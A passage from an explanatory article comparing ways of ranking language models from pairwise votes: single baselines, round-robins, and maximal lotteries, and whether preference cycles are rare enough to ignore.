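The baseline doesn't always matter this much. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in the Lao language, reports that switching its baseline to Claude Opus 4.1 changed the win rates but left the rankings largely the same.

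### Round-robins and maximal lotteries

A round-robin avoids dependence on a single baseline by comparing every pair of models. Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to the results and compared the ranking with Arena's. After an adjustment for answer length, the single-baseline ranking ordered 17 of the 190 pairs differently from Arena, and the round-robin ranking ordered 13 differently. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test with DeepSeek-V3, the round-robin ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.495 with Arena's, barely above the single-baseline average of 0.480.

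The full round-robin also requires 20 new matchups to add a model to a leaderboard of 20, compared with one for a fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues cut this to about five by matching each new model with opponents of similar estimated strength, and got almost the same agreement with Arena.

A round-robin still places every model on one scale. In the opening example, with equal votes for each pair, it would put A 119 Elo points ahead of B, although the two are even head-to-head.

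A maximal lottery doesn't need a single scale. It assigns each model a probability so that a model drawn at random from the mix wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. Khalaf and colleagues explain that such a mix always exists. A model that beats every other one, called a Condorcet winner, gets all the probability. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that when there is no such model, the lottery can spread the probability over several.

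A small change in the population can affect the two methods' results very differently. In the table, the remaining raters split equally between the other two rankings from the opening example.

| Raters who rank A, C, B | Average win rate in a round-robin | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | A 64%, C 50%, B 36% | A 100% |
| 48% | A 61%, C 50%, B 39% | A 48%, B 48%, C 4% |

The round-robin barely changes because A still beats C by a wide margin, but the lottery changes sharply because A now narrowly loses to B instead of narrowly beating it. At exactly 50%, any mix from all A to equal parts A and B qualifies. B can have up to half the probability because A's 75% against C makes up for B's 25%.

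The maximal lottery has an advantage over average win rates when developers release several versions of one model. Adding an exact copy of C to the opening example raises A's average round-robin win rate from 62.5% to 66.7% and lowers B's from 37.5% to 33.3%. In a maximal lottery, C and its copy would split C's original probability, leaving A's and B's probabilities unchanged.

On Arena data, the lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mix that Khalaf and colleagues designed to do well in every language also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

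A lottery is probably more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for assigning models to people, because people with fixed rankings are better off choosing for themselves.

### Are cycles rare enough to ignore?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that LLM judges contradict themselves on individual prompts, but argue that averaging over hundreds of prompts gives a ranking that is good enough in practice. Several results support this. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 1,140 trios of models, and *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) found one marginal violation of transitivity in a debate tournament with 55 pairs of models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in an early set of human Arena votes, though the votes violated stricter forms of transitivity.

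Cycles are easier to find when the "voters" are different kinds of measures. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. But it searched many combinations of measures and models, and counted a subject if it found even one cycle.

Someone ranking many models can usually reasonably ignore cycles in the overall results. Brocai and Becker add that contradictions mostly affect close pairs, where a mistake does little harm to the whole ranking. This is less reassuring for someone choosing between two even models, because theirs is a close pair.

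Two evenly matched models can also have different records against other models when there are no cycles. In the opening example, which contains no outright cycle, A and B differ by 50 points against C. Differences that large are probably rare among general-purpose models, given the typical error of about 2 points in Arena's votes. But a company that wants to replace C and has found A and B even should still compare each with C directly.
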